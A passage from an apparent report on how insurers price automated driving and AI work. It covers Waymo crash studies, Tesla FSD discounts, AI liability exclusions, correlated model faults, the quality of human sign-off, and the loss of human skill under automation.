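Waymo was involved in both studies. An outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted crashes instead of claims. Human and machine crash counts were hard to compare because companies had to report even minor crashes to the federal government, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. They therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes,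 64 of which involved a Waymo car with nobody driving.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for people driving in the same areas. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. Waymo did most of its driving in Phoenix, while people drove nearly as much in Los Angeles as in Phoenix, but weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes the overall reduction only from 68 percent to 67.

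The results vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, where the estimate is based on 25 crashes and has a plausible range of roughly 4 to 58 percent. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, based on only two crashes. No Waymo crash killed anyone during the study, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so the absence of deaths is very weak evidence about Waymo's fatal crash rate.

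Claims fell by about 90 percent and crashes by only 68 percent, probably in part because liability claims depend on who is to blame. A car hit from behind at a red light has had a crash, but its liability insurer usually pays nothing. Teoh and colleagues thought that the Waymo car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Waymo cars ran into the back of another car 91 percent less often than people did. A liability insurer's savings may therefore be larger than the drop in crashes.

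Waymo has since driven much further, passing 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. That March, it reported on its safety page 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, and estimated that 544 crashes had been avoided. David Harkey, who heads IIHS, stated the institute's conclusion more cautiously in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), saying that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale."

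### What insurers still want to know

Two weeks before IIHS released its study, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) called for a different kind of evidence. It said insurers need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they can rate automated miles differently from human ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

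The frequency of Waymo's claims is now fairly well known, but their severity is less clear, partly because of the roads Waymo drives on. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. The study excluded motorways for both groups, but it had no data on mileage by speed limit, so it could not compare them on similar roads. Slow streets have many junctions where cars can crash, so they may not lower Waymo's crash rate, but they probably make its crashes less severe.

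Ownership also affects the injury rate, because a robotaxi often drives to its next customer empty, while a private car always has at least one person in it. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 81 percent of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the crashes with passengers. Empty trips lower the injury rate without the machine driving any better, though the insurer still saves money. Another bias makes robotaxis look worse, because a passenger hurt when a robotaxi hits a lamp post can claim against the company, while a driver who hits one alone has nobody to claim against.

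The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a fair picture of how people drive, and it is the right comparison for an insurer who charges everyone the same price. A sober, attentive driver is safer than average, so the machine's advantage over her is smaller than 68 percent, though none of these studies measured how much smaller.

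NAMIC (2026) expects crashes between automated and human-driven cars to involve several insurance policies and complicated factual disputes about causation. Manufacturers hold the data that could settle such disputes, and in October 2025 NAMIC complained that no clear legal framework determines who owns the data or who may see them. Another trade group, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, wants insurers to be able to tell which driving systems and software a car has. APCIA (2026) calls this essential for underwriting and for getting regulators to approve rates.

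Software makes the problem unusual. A population of human drivers changes slowly, so ten-year-old claims still say something about next year's. Each new release of a driving system, Jang points out, changes the insured risk at a stroke. Insurers usually deal with thin data by mixing a customer's own record with the average for similar customers. The weight on the customer's own record is

Z = w / (w + K)

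where w is the exposure (here, miles) and K is larger when claims are noisy and smaller when customers really do differ from one another. Jang fitted a more elaborate version to 648 reported Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas and found weights of only 0.12 to 0.46 for each city's record. Suppose the average is six crashes per million miles and one city has recorded four. Under the simple formula, an insurer would assume 5.1 crashes there at the higher weight and 5.8 at the lower.

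These weights show how little data an insurer has when a company moves to Miami or releases new software. More than 90 percent of the miles were in three cities, and few are left in each group once the insurer divides them by software version and quarter. The weights concern differences between Waymo's own cities, so they don't cast doubt on its advantage over human drivers.

The evidence is also all about Waymo, which publishes its mileage. Its competitors mostly do not, so outsiders cannot work out their crash rates. In the IIHS study, 50 of the 159 police-reportable crashes involved Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. An insurer that gave every driverless car Waymo's rate would have badly misjudged some of them, quite possibly including Cruise's.

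### Half price for the machine's miles

Lemonade, an American insurer that sells mainly through an app, offered the first policy to price miles driven by the machine separately. In January 2026 it announced that it would charge about 50 percent less per mile while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software was engaged, starting in Arizona that month and in Oregon a month later. Lemonade connects directly to the customer's Tesla to check whether FSD is engaged. It also adjusts the price for the software version and promises that "the safer FSD software becomes, the more our prices will drop".

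Lemonade extended the product to Colorado in June. In October, it opened the product to older Teslas running a reduced version of the software (Lemonade, 2026). The 50 percent discount may not be purely an estimate of risk. It rests on Lemonade's interpretation of Tesla's own safety data, according to Recamara (2026) in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*, so Tesla supplies much of the evidence for a discount that makes its cars cheaper to own. Lemonade also has to attract customers to a new product, and Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) describes the launch as a bid to profit from interest in the technology.

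Tesla's insurance arm, which should know at least as much about FSD as Lemonade does, had introduced a smaller discount about a year earlier. *Lemonade FSD Insurance*, a post by a seller of Tesla parts, puts it at up to 10 percent, with the full amount going to customers who use FSD for at least half of their miles. If FSD halved the cost of insuring a mile, a driver who used it for half of their miles would cost a quarter less to insure. The comparison is rough because the discount applies only to some parts of the policy, but it suggests that Lemonade's figure is somewhat high or that Tesla was keeping some of the saving.

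Zurich's Australian arm followed in September 2026. It now treats owners of Model 3 and Model Y cars with FSD as lower risks but has not said how much they will save. Alex Morgan, its head of general insurance, based the decision on early claims data in which automated trips had fewer collisions (Insurance Business, *Zurich ties cheaper Tesla premiums to FSD mode in Australian first*, 2026). These data are better evidence than a manufacturer's statistics, though Insurance Business describes the underwriters' view of the risk as preliminary. Morgan added that the software does little to reduce losses from hail, theft or runaway shopping trolleys.

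Such losses fall under the part of a car policy that covers damage to the owner's car, and that part is expensive for a Tesla. Recamara puts the average cost of insuring a Tesla at $4,149 a year, compared with $2,513 for all vehicles, and attributes the difference mainly to repairs. Even a minor collision can require recalibrating sensors. If the machine halves the number of crashes but each crash costs 40 percent more to repair, the expected loss falls by 30 percent instead of 50.

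Recamara writes that traditional insurers have largely treated all Tesla miles alike, whether or not FSD was on. Insuring a robotaxi company is a separate and simpler business, with one customer and no human driver. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (October 2026) reported that new policies were appearing for robotaxi companies because standard ones did not fit.

Under both the Lemonade and Zurich policies, the person in the driver's seat still has to supervise. In Australia that person also remains legally responsible for the car, and much the same is true for Level 2 cars in America. Carrier Management (2026) notes that nearly every insured vehicle is at Level 2 or below, so a human is legally driving even when marketing suggests otherwise.

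The discount therefore rewards her for handing over the task while she keeps the liability. If FSD runs a red light and she fails to stop it, the victim can claim against her, and the claim may raise her next premium. In the terms of the first section, she has moved from decider to supervisor. The insurer still needs her to supervise well, since it pays when she doesn't. Tesla's cabin camera checks that she is watching the road, and the car pulls over if she isn't. Even so, IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising makes people less attentive and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

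### Why a supervised mile is hard to price

Waymo's crash record comes from miles on which nobody in the car could step in, whereas FSD's leaves out the crashes that an attentive driver prevented. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the software makes 200 dangerous mistakes per million miles and the driver catches all but one, leaving one crash. If she would have two crashes per million miles driving by herself, a 50 percent discount looks right. Now suppose she gets used to the system and misses three of the 200. The software is no worse than before, but she now has three crashes per million miles with it, more than she would have driving alone.

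An insurer that sees only crashes and miles cannot tell how much of the safety comes from the human supervisor. With access to the car's data, it could count how often drivers take over and measure how close the car came to hitting something. It would also need a rule for crashes that happen just after a takeover. If those miles count as human driving, the machine's worst moments go on the person's record. Teoh and colleagues avoided this by counting the automation as still operating when a supervisor grabbed the wheel to avoid a crash.

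Drivers also choose when to use the machine. They may turn it on for an empty main road and drive themselves through roadworks in the rain. In the next example, the person and FSD are equally safe, each with one crash per million miles on easy roads and four on hard ones. The driver travels equally far on both kinds of road but uses FSD for 80 percent of the easy miles and 20 percent of the hard ones.

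| Who drives | Share of miles on easy roads | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| FSD | 80% | 1.6 |
| Person | 20% | 3.4 |
| Either one, for all the miles | 50% | 2.5 |

FSD appears to be 53 percent safer, although it has no effect on safety. Charging half price for FSD miles would still match past claims, because those miles did have fewer crashes. But if the driver responds by switching FSD on everywhere to save money, FSD miles will average 2.5 crashes per million instead of 1.6, and the insurer will collect too little.

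Lemonade should therefore find out over time whether its discount was right, at least for its own customers. It can remove much of this error by sorting miles by road type and weather before comparing them. It cannot rely on Waymo's numbers, because a Level 4 car crashing less without help does not prove that a Level 2 car would too, or that the person supervising it will stay awake.

### What would happen to human drivers' premiums

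Abbott predicted in 2018 that insurance for people who drive themselves could become prohibitively expensive. So far, insurers have widened the price gap by discounting automated driving, without announcing an increase for driving by hand. Some forces could still raise the price for human drivers, while others could hold it down.

When an insurer starts pricing human-driven miles and FSD miles separately, human driving can become more expensive even if it is no riskier than before. Suppose a group of Tesla owners has been paying 6 cents a mile whoever drives, half of their miles are on FSD, and an FSD mile costs the insurer half as much as a human one. To collect the same money with separate prices, the insurer has to charge 4 cents for an FSD mile and 8 for a human one. People who drive themselves then pay a third more per mile because FSD users no longer subsidise them.

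The same could happen across a whole market if careful drivers switch first and leave a riskier group behind. But the remaining drivers would share the road with cars that are better at avoiding them. In the IIHS study, other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended each other, which may reflect this benefit. That estimate rests on only 13 such crashes, so the true figure could be anywhere from 65 percent less to 3 percent more.

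A small invented market shows how the two effects combine. It has 90 careful drivers who each cause $500 of liability claims a year and 10 risky ones who each cause $1,500. Half of the 100 switch to machines. Two-thirds of the claims come from collisions with other cars, and a machine-driven car avoids a quarter of the collisions that a human driver would have caused. Safer traffic then cuts everyone's claims by one-twelfth (2/3 × 1/2 × 1/4).

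| Who switches | Average claims of remaining drivers | After the gain from safer traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $600 | $600 |
| A cross-section | $600 | $550 |
| 50 careful drivers | $700 | $642 |
| All 10 risky drivers and 40 careful ones | $500 | $458 |

Premiums for human drivers rise only if careful drivers are the first to switch to automated driving, and it isn't obvious that they will be. People who can afford a new car with the software may well be older and safer than those who can't. But someone with failing eyesight, or with several past claims and a high premium, has more to gain by letting the machine drive.

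The increase in the third row also depends on class rating. A careful driver who remains in the class causes only $458 of claims but pays $642, because the insurer cannot tell her from the risky drivers. It would take decades of her claims records to show that she is careful. Data on her braking, speed and phone use build up within months, and Lemonade already offers further discounts for safe driving. The connection that counts machine miles can thus keep insurers from charging careful drivers for the claims of risky ones, but it requires letting the insurer watch them drive. Risky drivers would then pay something closer to $1,375, which is their own $1,500 of claims less a twelfth, and the increase might lead them to stop driving.

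Repair costs could raise premiums for human drivers even if the pool of insured drivers stayed the same. Driverless cars carry expensive sensors in exposed places, and when a human driver damages them, that driver's liability insurance pays. Each customer also pays a larger share of fixed costs, such as running a claims department, as the number of customers falls. Neither effect looks large enough to make driving unaffordable, and the kind of change in the legal standard that Abbott wanted would probably matter more.

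### Regulators and compulsory cover

Most US states require insurers to file their car insurance rates, and the usual legal test rules out rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An insurer could justify charging more for human driving by showing that claims from the remaining human drivers had risen, but hardly by saying that it would prefer customers to use machines. The test therefore does not prevent the increase in the third row of the table.

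Regulators can also slow the splitting of the market. In September 2026 Beinsure's *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (2026) reported that the state had rejected a filing by Tesla's insurance company because it would have covered only Teslas. A Tesla-only insurer could draw the owners of highly automated cars out of the general pool, leaving the remaining drivers to share the cost of their claims among themselves. New York may not have rejected the filing to prevent this, but the rejection delays it.

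Nearly every state requires car owners to have liability insurance, so states also keep arrangements for drivers whom no company wants, and a person with a licence can normally find a policy at some price. But under the same laws, she cannot lawfully own a car without paying that price. If it rose beyond what she could afford, she would have to stop driving, let a machine drive or drive uninsured. Some people would surely drive uninsured, leaving the victims the law was meant to protect worse off.

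Actual premiums do not yet settle the matter, because any effect of automated driving on the pool of human drivers would still be too small to see. Insurify, a comparison site, estimated that the average cost of American car insurance fell by 6 percent in 2025, according to Carrier Management. In Australia, premiums for comprehensive cover have risen by roughly 50 percent since 2019. Machines can have had very little to do with either change. In the areas that IIHS studied, Waymo drove about one mile for every 2,000 that people drove in 2024. The total distance Australians have ever covered on FSD is about 1/2,000 of what they drive in a year.

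### One household's bill

The difference between a wider gap and a higher price is easiest to see on a monthly bill. Lemonade's pay-per-mile customers pay a base rate plus a few cents a mile, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*. In an example with invented numbers, a household with a suitable Tesla drives 1,000 miles a month and pays a base rate of $50.

| Situation | Rate for human / FSD miles | Bill if a person drives | Bill if FSD drives | Gap |
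|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price for all miles | 6¢ / 6¢ | $110 | $110 | $0 |
| FSD miles at half price | 6¢ / 3¢ | $110 | $80 | $30 |
| Both rates fall, FSD's faster | 5¢ / 1¢ | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| The subsidy for human miles ends | 8¢ / 4¢ | $130 | $90 | $40 |

Halving the rate per mile cuts the bill by 27 percent, because the base rate does not change. The gap is $40 in both of the last two rows, but the human driver pays $10 less than at the start in one and $20 more in the other. A household with this car has the same financial reason to hand over the driving in both cases. A household with an old car and no FSD cannot get the discount, so it is better off in the first case and worse off in the second.

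The difference in insurance price is small compared with the other costs. By the displacement rule, a household that already has FSD and is indifferent between driving and supervising will let the car drive for any saving at all. At 3 cents a mile, a 20-mile trip saves 60 cents, and someone who enjoys driving, or finds supervising more tiring, may well pay that much to drive. A household that has to buy the software first needs a much bigger saving. In Australia FSD costs A$149 a month, which few drivers could recover from an insurance discount. People are more likely to subscribe for the convenience and then use the system more because it makes their insurance cheaper.

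There is no good evidence yet that these prices lead people to do less of the driving themselves. The policies are new, available in few places and open only to owners of one make of car. Bolivar (2026), in *Insurers price ADAS on fitment, but drivers keep switching it off*, reports that only 57 percent of drivers regularly use driver-assistance systems, a category that includes far simpler features than FSD. Many people evidently have these systems and choose not to use them. We can't tell from this figure how many would change their minds to save 3 cents a mile.

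Tesla and Lemonade could test whether the discount leads owners to let FSD drive more of their miles. The discount reached Arizona in January, Oregon about a month later and Colorado in June, and the cars record every mile driven with FSD engaged. If the share of miles driven by humans fell in each state soon after the discount arrived, but not in similar states without it, the discount would be the likely cause.

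## 2025 and 2026: insurers of other work exclude AI or ask for human sign-off

While some car insurers were cutting the price of miles that cars drove themselves, insurers of other work were preparing to stop covering AI. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 American insurance groups filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026. By April, regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

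Before the exclusions, most businesses had cover for AI without having asked for it, because a typical liability policy doesn't mention which tools the customer uses. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) was still in such policies in March 2026. An accountancy firm with silent cover that gives half its work to an agent still pays a premium that its insurer set for accountants. As long as its cover stays silent, replacing people with agents neither raises nor lowers the firm's premium.

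### What the exclusions remove

W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted the broadest AI exclusion. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) describes it as an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers' liability, fiduciary liability, and errors and omissions insurance. Errors and omissions insurance covers professionals, such as consultants, whose mistakes cost their clients money. The exclusion removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a defendant could lose cover merely because a lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

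Verisk took a narrower approach. Its Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms that many American insurers use. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to attach ISO's generative-AI exclusions to general liability policies, which cover claims such as a visitor's injury, damaged property or defamation. ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues object that this definition lumps together programs that write text and agents that move money. A program that only sorts scans into urgent and routine might fall outside the definition, though lawyers could argue about whether its answer is a "response".

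Most of the filings use ISO's templates. An insurer that files an exclusion can choose whether to use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate policy and found that some of the risks have no cover under any of the eight. A company can still insure against others, such as injuries from a defective AI product or discrimination by a hiring tool. The comparison marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but that count makes insurers' retreat look more complete than it is, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. If exactly one policy covered each of the 14, the table would still show 98 exclusions.

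An exclusion as broad as Berkley's protects the jobs of people who work without AI, but it does little for people who supervise it. In the invented clinic from the first section, the machine cost $15 a scan without insurance, and adding a reviewer would raise that to $28. The clinic would still be uninsured with a reviewer, because it would still be using AI. She would save it only $2 in expected losses, compared with the $5.60 she saved in premiums when the clinic could insure the machine. Small clinics that cannot bear the risk themselves would still keep their radiologists, but a hospital group that can bear it would have less reason than before to keep a reviewer.

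### Why insurers are retreating

Insurers have few past AI claims, and the amounts vary too much to give a useful average. A refund policy invented by its chatbot cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over copyright. Trout and colleagues report an index in which AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent from 2023 to 2025, but they warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst losses are growing, as wrongful-death suits follow the early disputes over refunds. As with American trucks, fewer incidents per unit of use need not mean lower premiums.

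The law adds uncertainty about who will pay. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a firm that pays $20,000 a year could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI for a $2 million loss. The firm would bear the rest, perhaps with its insurer if its policy doesn't mention AI. CSIS notes that a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

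The biggest problem for insurers is that one fault can affect many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers cannot afford one mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers.

An invented example shows what this does to the loading. An insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each claim costs $100,000, and the insurer must be able to pay all claims in a once-in-a-century bad year. Investors want 10 percent a year on the capital it holds for this. When people do the work, each clinic has a 1 percent chance of a claim. The insurer expects 10 claims a year and must be able to pay 18.

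When machines do the work, each clinic has a 0.3 percent chance of a separate claim, but about once in 50 years a bad update produces claims at 100 clinics. That averages five claims a year, half as many as when humans do the work. But in a once-a-century year the insurer has to pay about 103 claims, so it holds $9.8 million beyond its expected losses, which costs $980 per clinic each year.

| Who does the work | Expected loss per clinic | Cost of capital | Premium |
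|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1,000 | $80 | $1,080 |
| Machines, all using one model | $500 | $980 | $1,480 |
| Machines, split evenly among five models | $500 | $210 | $710 |
| Machines using one model, with the shared fault excluded | $300 | $50 | $350 |

The machines cause half the losses but cost 37 percent more to insure. Signing up another 1,000 clinics would lower the capital cost for human work from $80 to $55, but the capital cost for the machines would stay at $980. Splitting the clinics among five models would help much more, if the models fail separately and each fault hits only a tenth of that model's users.

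The last row matters most for people's jobs. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, at least for now. That would cut the premium for the machine to about a third of the premium for a human. The clinics would then bear the losses from a shared fault themselves, at an average of $200 per clinic per year. When the fault occurred, 100 clinics would each owe $100,000 with no insurance, and patients would bear whatever those clinics could not pay. A narrow exclusion meant to protect insurers from AI could therefore make machines look much cheaper than people, while a broad one like Berkley's makes machines uninsurable.

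### What insurers will cover, and at what price

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers false outputs and poor performance up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers agents up to $50 million. Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues call the products on the market expensive, often narrow and in short supply. AXA XL covers generative AI only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, which excludes a small firm that relies on ChatGPT.

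These insurers want evidence of control before they sell cover, but they don't necessarily require a human to sign off on every decision. AIUC requires customers to meet its standard for AI agents, with outside tests every quarter. Underwriters at Beazley, a London insurer, ask a fixed set of questions about how a customer governs its AI. Afroze goes further and proposes industry pools that would require human involvement in high-impact decisions and recover money from members who ignore the rule. She models them on the mutual clubs through which shipowners have insured each other since 1855.

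Many organisations keep human sign-off even when no insurer asks for it. Xu and colleagues say this is because organisations want somebody to be accountable when an agent makes a costly mistake. They think sign-off is reasonable for high-risk actions, but warn that requiring it for every action weakens the case for automation.

None of these products changes a doctor's or lawyer's own premium according to whether she uses AI, but malpractice insurers have rewarded safer methods before. In the 1970s premiums for American anaesthetists were rising, and insurers joined the profession's national society in a project that studied past claims and drew up safer practices. Trout and colleagues report that insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for those who adopted them. A malpractice insurer could offer a similar discount for a second reading by a machine once its claims data showed a benefit.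 If most doctors took the discount, the full price would start to look like a surcharge on those who worked without the machine.

PYMNTS reported that Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire would start selling insurance for AI robots in Japan in November 2026, at about 20 percent more than conventional industrial cover. The policy pays for repairs and for injuries or damage to others. When a robot breaks down, it also pays the wages of replacement workers or the rent of another robot. Part of the extra 20 percent therefore pays for added benefits rather than for greater danger.

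The surcharge is unlikely to save many jobs, because a factory that pays $5,000 a year for conventional cover would pay $1,000 more, much less than a worker's annual wage. The clause on replacement workers puts a price on a human fallback. The insurer can cover replacement workers' wages cheaply only while people who can do the job are easy to find. If they became scarce, the clause would cost more, or the factory would have to rent another robot, which might have the same fault.

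The Chinese insurer CPIC sells cover for humanoid robots by the day, week or month. In Britain, the insurer Tokio Marine HCC International and the broker Adrian Flux announced in October what they call the country's first household policy for a humanoid robot (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage*).

### A reviewer who checks and one who takes the blame

A policy that requires human approval could preserve a job in which the reviewer has time to examine each case, can see the information the machine used, and can stop the decision without having to justify the delay to her manager. It could also preserve a job that looks the same on an organisation chart, but in which she approves whatever appears on the screen and is held responsible if something goes wrong. Froomkin and colleagues feared this second outcome, a moral "crumple zone".

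The time a reviewer spends on each decision affects both the cost of review and the claims it prevents. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions with 10 errors, and each uncaught error leads to a $2,000 claim. A reviewer paid $60 an hour spends five minutes on each decision and catches six errors. Her review costs $5,000 and prevents $12,000 of claims. A second reviewer on the same pay spends 20 seconds on each decision and catches one error, so her review costs about $333 and prevents $2,000 of claims.

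Careful review leaves the firm and its insurer better off in total, but the firm pays for it and the insurer gets the savings unless it passes them on. If the insurer gives the same $3,000 discount for any human approval, the firm gains $2,667 from the quick reviewer and loses $2,000 on the careful one, so it will choose the quick one. The insurer will then find that approval prevents only $2,000 of claims and cut the discount, which makes careful review even less attractive.

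A sign-off requirement by itself guarantees only a signature. After a claim, an insurer can easily check whether somebody signed, but it can hardly tell how carefully that person reviewed the work. It may also have little reason to care. If a doctor's signature moves the claim from the software company to the doctor, the software company's insurer saves money even if the doctor catches no errors. An insurer that covers both has more reason to want careful review.

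A human signature doesn't always shift the blame, though. Afroze recounts a housing discrimination case against SafeRent, which sold software for screening tenants. Landlords had the final say on each applicant, but the court did not excuse SafeRent for that reason, and the company agreed to pay $2.3 million. The experiments with mock jurors also suggest that a doctor who reads the scan before seeing the machine's result is blamed less than one who looks only afterwards. An insurer that expects courts to agree would have reason to pay for an independent reading.

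To secure that kind of work, a policy would have to specify what the reviewer can do and how much time she has. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask how often people override an agent and whether it accepts their corrections. The override rate is hard to interpret alone. If a reviewer overrides one decision in 1,000, the agent may be excellent or she may have stopped paying attention. An insurer could find out which by planting a few known errors among the cases and checking whether she catches them.

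Competition will make careful review harder to maintain. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating work keeps falling while human time limits how much anyone can check. They expect fewer people to take responsibility for more machine output. If output grows tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, a reviewer who had five minutes per decision will have 30 seconds. This economic model has not been tested against much data, but nothing in an ordinary sign-off clause would prevent review time from shrinking this way.

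### Whether insurers can regulate how people work

The argument so far depends on insurers noticing how their customers work and charging accordingly. *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argues that insurers can regulate conduct this way, sometimes better than governments. An insurer collects information from thousands of customers and loses money when it misjudges them. It can also reward a precaution before anyone gets hurt, whereas a court usually rules afterwards.

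Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its mark became almost a requirement for getting cover. Insurers and the profession both helped make anaesthesia safer, and deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports.

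Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, expect AI insurance to develop like cyber insurance, where most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry. In 2012, American officials hoped cyber insurance would spread good security. But insurers relied on questionnaires, which cannot show whether a customer has set up its safeguards properly. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by the same pair, adds that brokers and customers resist intrusive inspections, and that an insurer who insists on them may lose business. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

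The two sides disagree even about multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making it a standard precaution. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that a company can answer "yes" on the form and still leave old accounts unprotected. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers now take up to 25 percent off the price for excellent security. Both accounts can be true if revenue and industry determine most of the price and security adjusts the rest.

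The sceptics have the better case on AI at present, because insurers have very little data and AI systems are harder to inspect than login settings. The sceptics also expect insurers to ask for symbolic safeguards that help in court without making anyone safer, and a human signature could easily become one of these. But they make an exception for crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to model, so their argument does not count against the motor discounts.

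If insurers do use crude measures, whether that slows the displacement of people depends on the measure. Pricing by revenue neither slows it nor speeds it up. Suppose a consultancy with $10 million in revenue pays 1 percent of that, or $100,000, for liability cover. It then replaces 20 analysts with an AI system, which halves its expected claims, and its revenue stays the same. The firm saves on wages, but its premium doesn't change. The premium would also stay the same if the system doubled its claims, at least until the insurer revised its rates.

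Malpractice insurers commonly charge for each doctor, by specialty and place, and this crude measure has the opposite effect. If a hospital pays a $20,000 premium for each of four radiologists and then uses AI to manage with two, its premiums immediately fall from $80,000 to $40,000, even if it reads as many scans and makes as many mistakes as before. The insurer would eventually see more claims per radiologist and raise the price, but by then the other two radiologists might have left.

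### What could reverse the pressure

Insurers would first have to identify the AI risk they already carry. In 2019 Lloyd's of London began requiring its insurers to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, and both CSIS and Trout et al. want the same requirement for AI. It would lead to more exclusions at first. But customers who knew they had no cover would look for it, and the insurers who sold it would start to collect claims data on AI separately from other losses.

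Pooling the data would speed this up, since no single insurer has many AI claims. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses. Schwarcz and Wolff, who have doubts about insurers, also want to require companies to report AI harms. Old claims will still be a poor guide to new models, so Trout and colleagues propose basing prices partly on repeated tests of the customer's own system and on how much the customer uses it.

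Xu and colleagues go further and price each action an agent takes during a job. Deleting a database carries far more risk than reading a file, and the price also depends on how much the customer could lose. In a test on 1,000 records of agents doing software tasks, using review and other controls only where they would pay for themselves cut the estimated average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. If insurers adopted this approach, a reviewer who now signs off on everything might see only one case in ten. She would have more time for each case, but the firm would need fewer reviewers.

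Shared faults would remain expensive until somebody limited them or took over the cost. In the 1,000-clinic example, machines become cheaper to insure than people once a bad update can reach no more than about 65 clinics instead of 100. A supplier might do this by releasing updates in stages. A government could also promise to pay for the largest losses, as the United States does for nuclear accidents. CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a scheme. If the government charged too little for that promise, taxpayers would subsidise machines that compete with people, whose separate mistakes need no such protection.

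Nobody knows how long a market for AI cover will take to develop. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become an ordinary product. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, insurance law scholars cited by CSIS, expect AI cover to develop in much the same way and consider the worry about uninsurable AI exaggerated or unwarranted. Trout and colleagues think large companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

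Insurers' pressure to keep humans in control will probably reverse first in narrow jobs that produce many similar records. Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price coverage for an agent only in a defined role with limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent does too many different things to build up a comparable history. Munich Re already insures the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgage applications, after evaluating the tool. Renewing routine prescriptions and reading one kind of scan are similarly narrow. Insuring a machine for those jobs could become cheaper than insuring a person, even while insurers still refuse to cover an agent that runs a whole office.

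## 2025 and 2026: what happens to human skill when the machine does the work

A clinic that lets a machine read its scans may keep a radiologist for the days when the machine fails, but she is useful then only if she can still read scans well by herself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the cases it cannot handle, which are usually the hardest. It also takes away the daily practice that would prepare them for those cases. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) calls this the automation paradox, because how often the machine fails determines both how often people need their skill and how often they use it.

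Cheaper insurance for the machine's work gives a firm one more reason to have its staff practice that work less. A policy that requires a human fallback makes the firm keep someone employed, but doesn't ensure that the person keeps practicing.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

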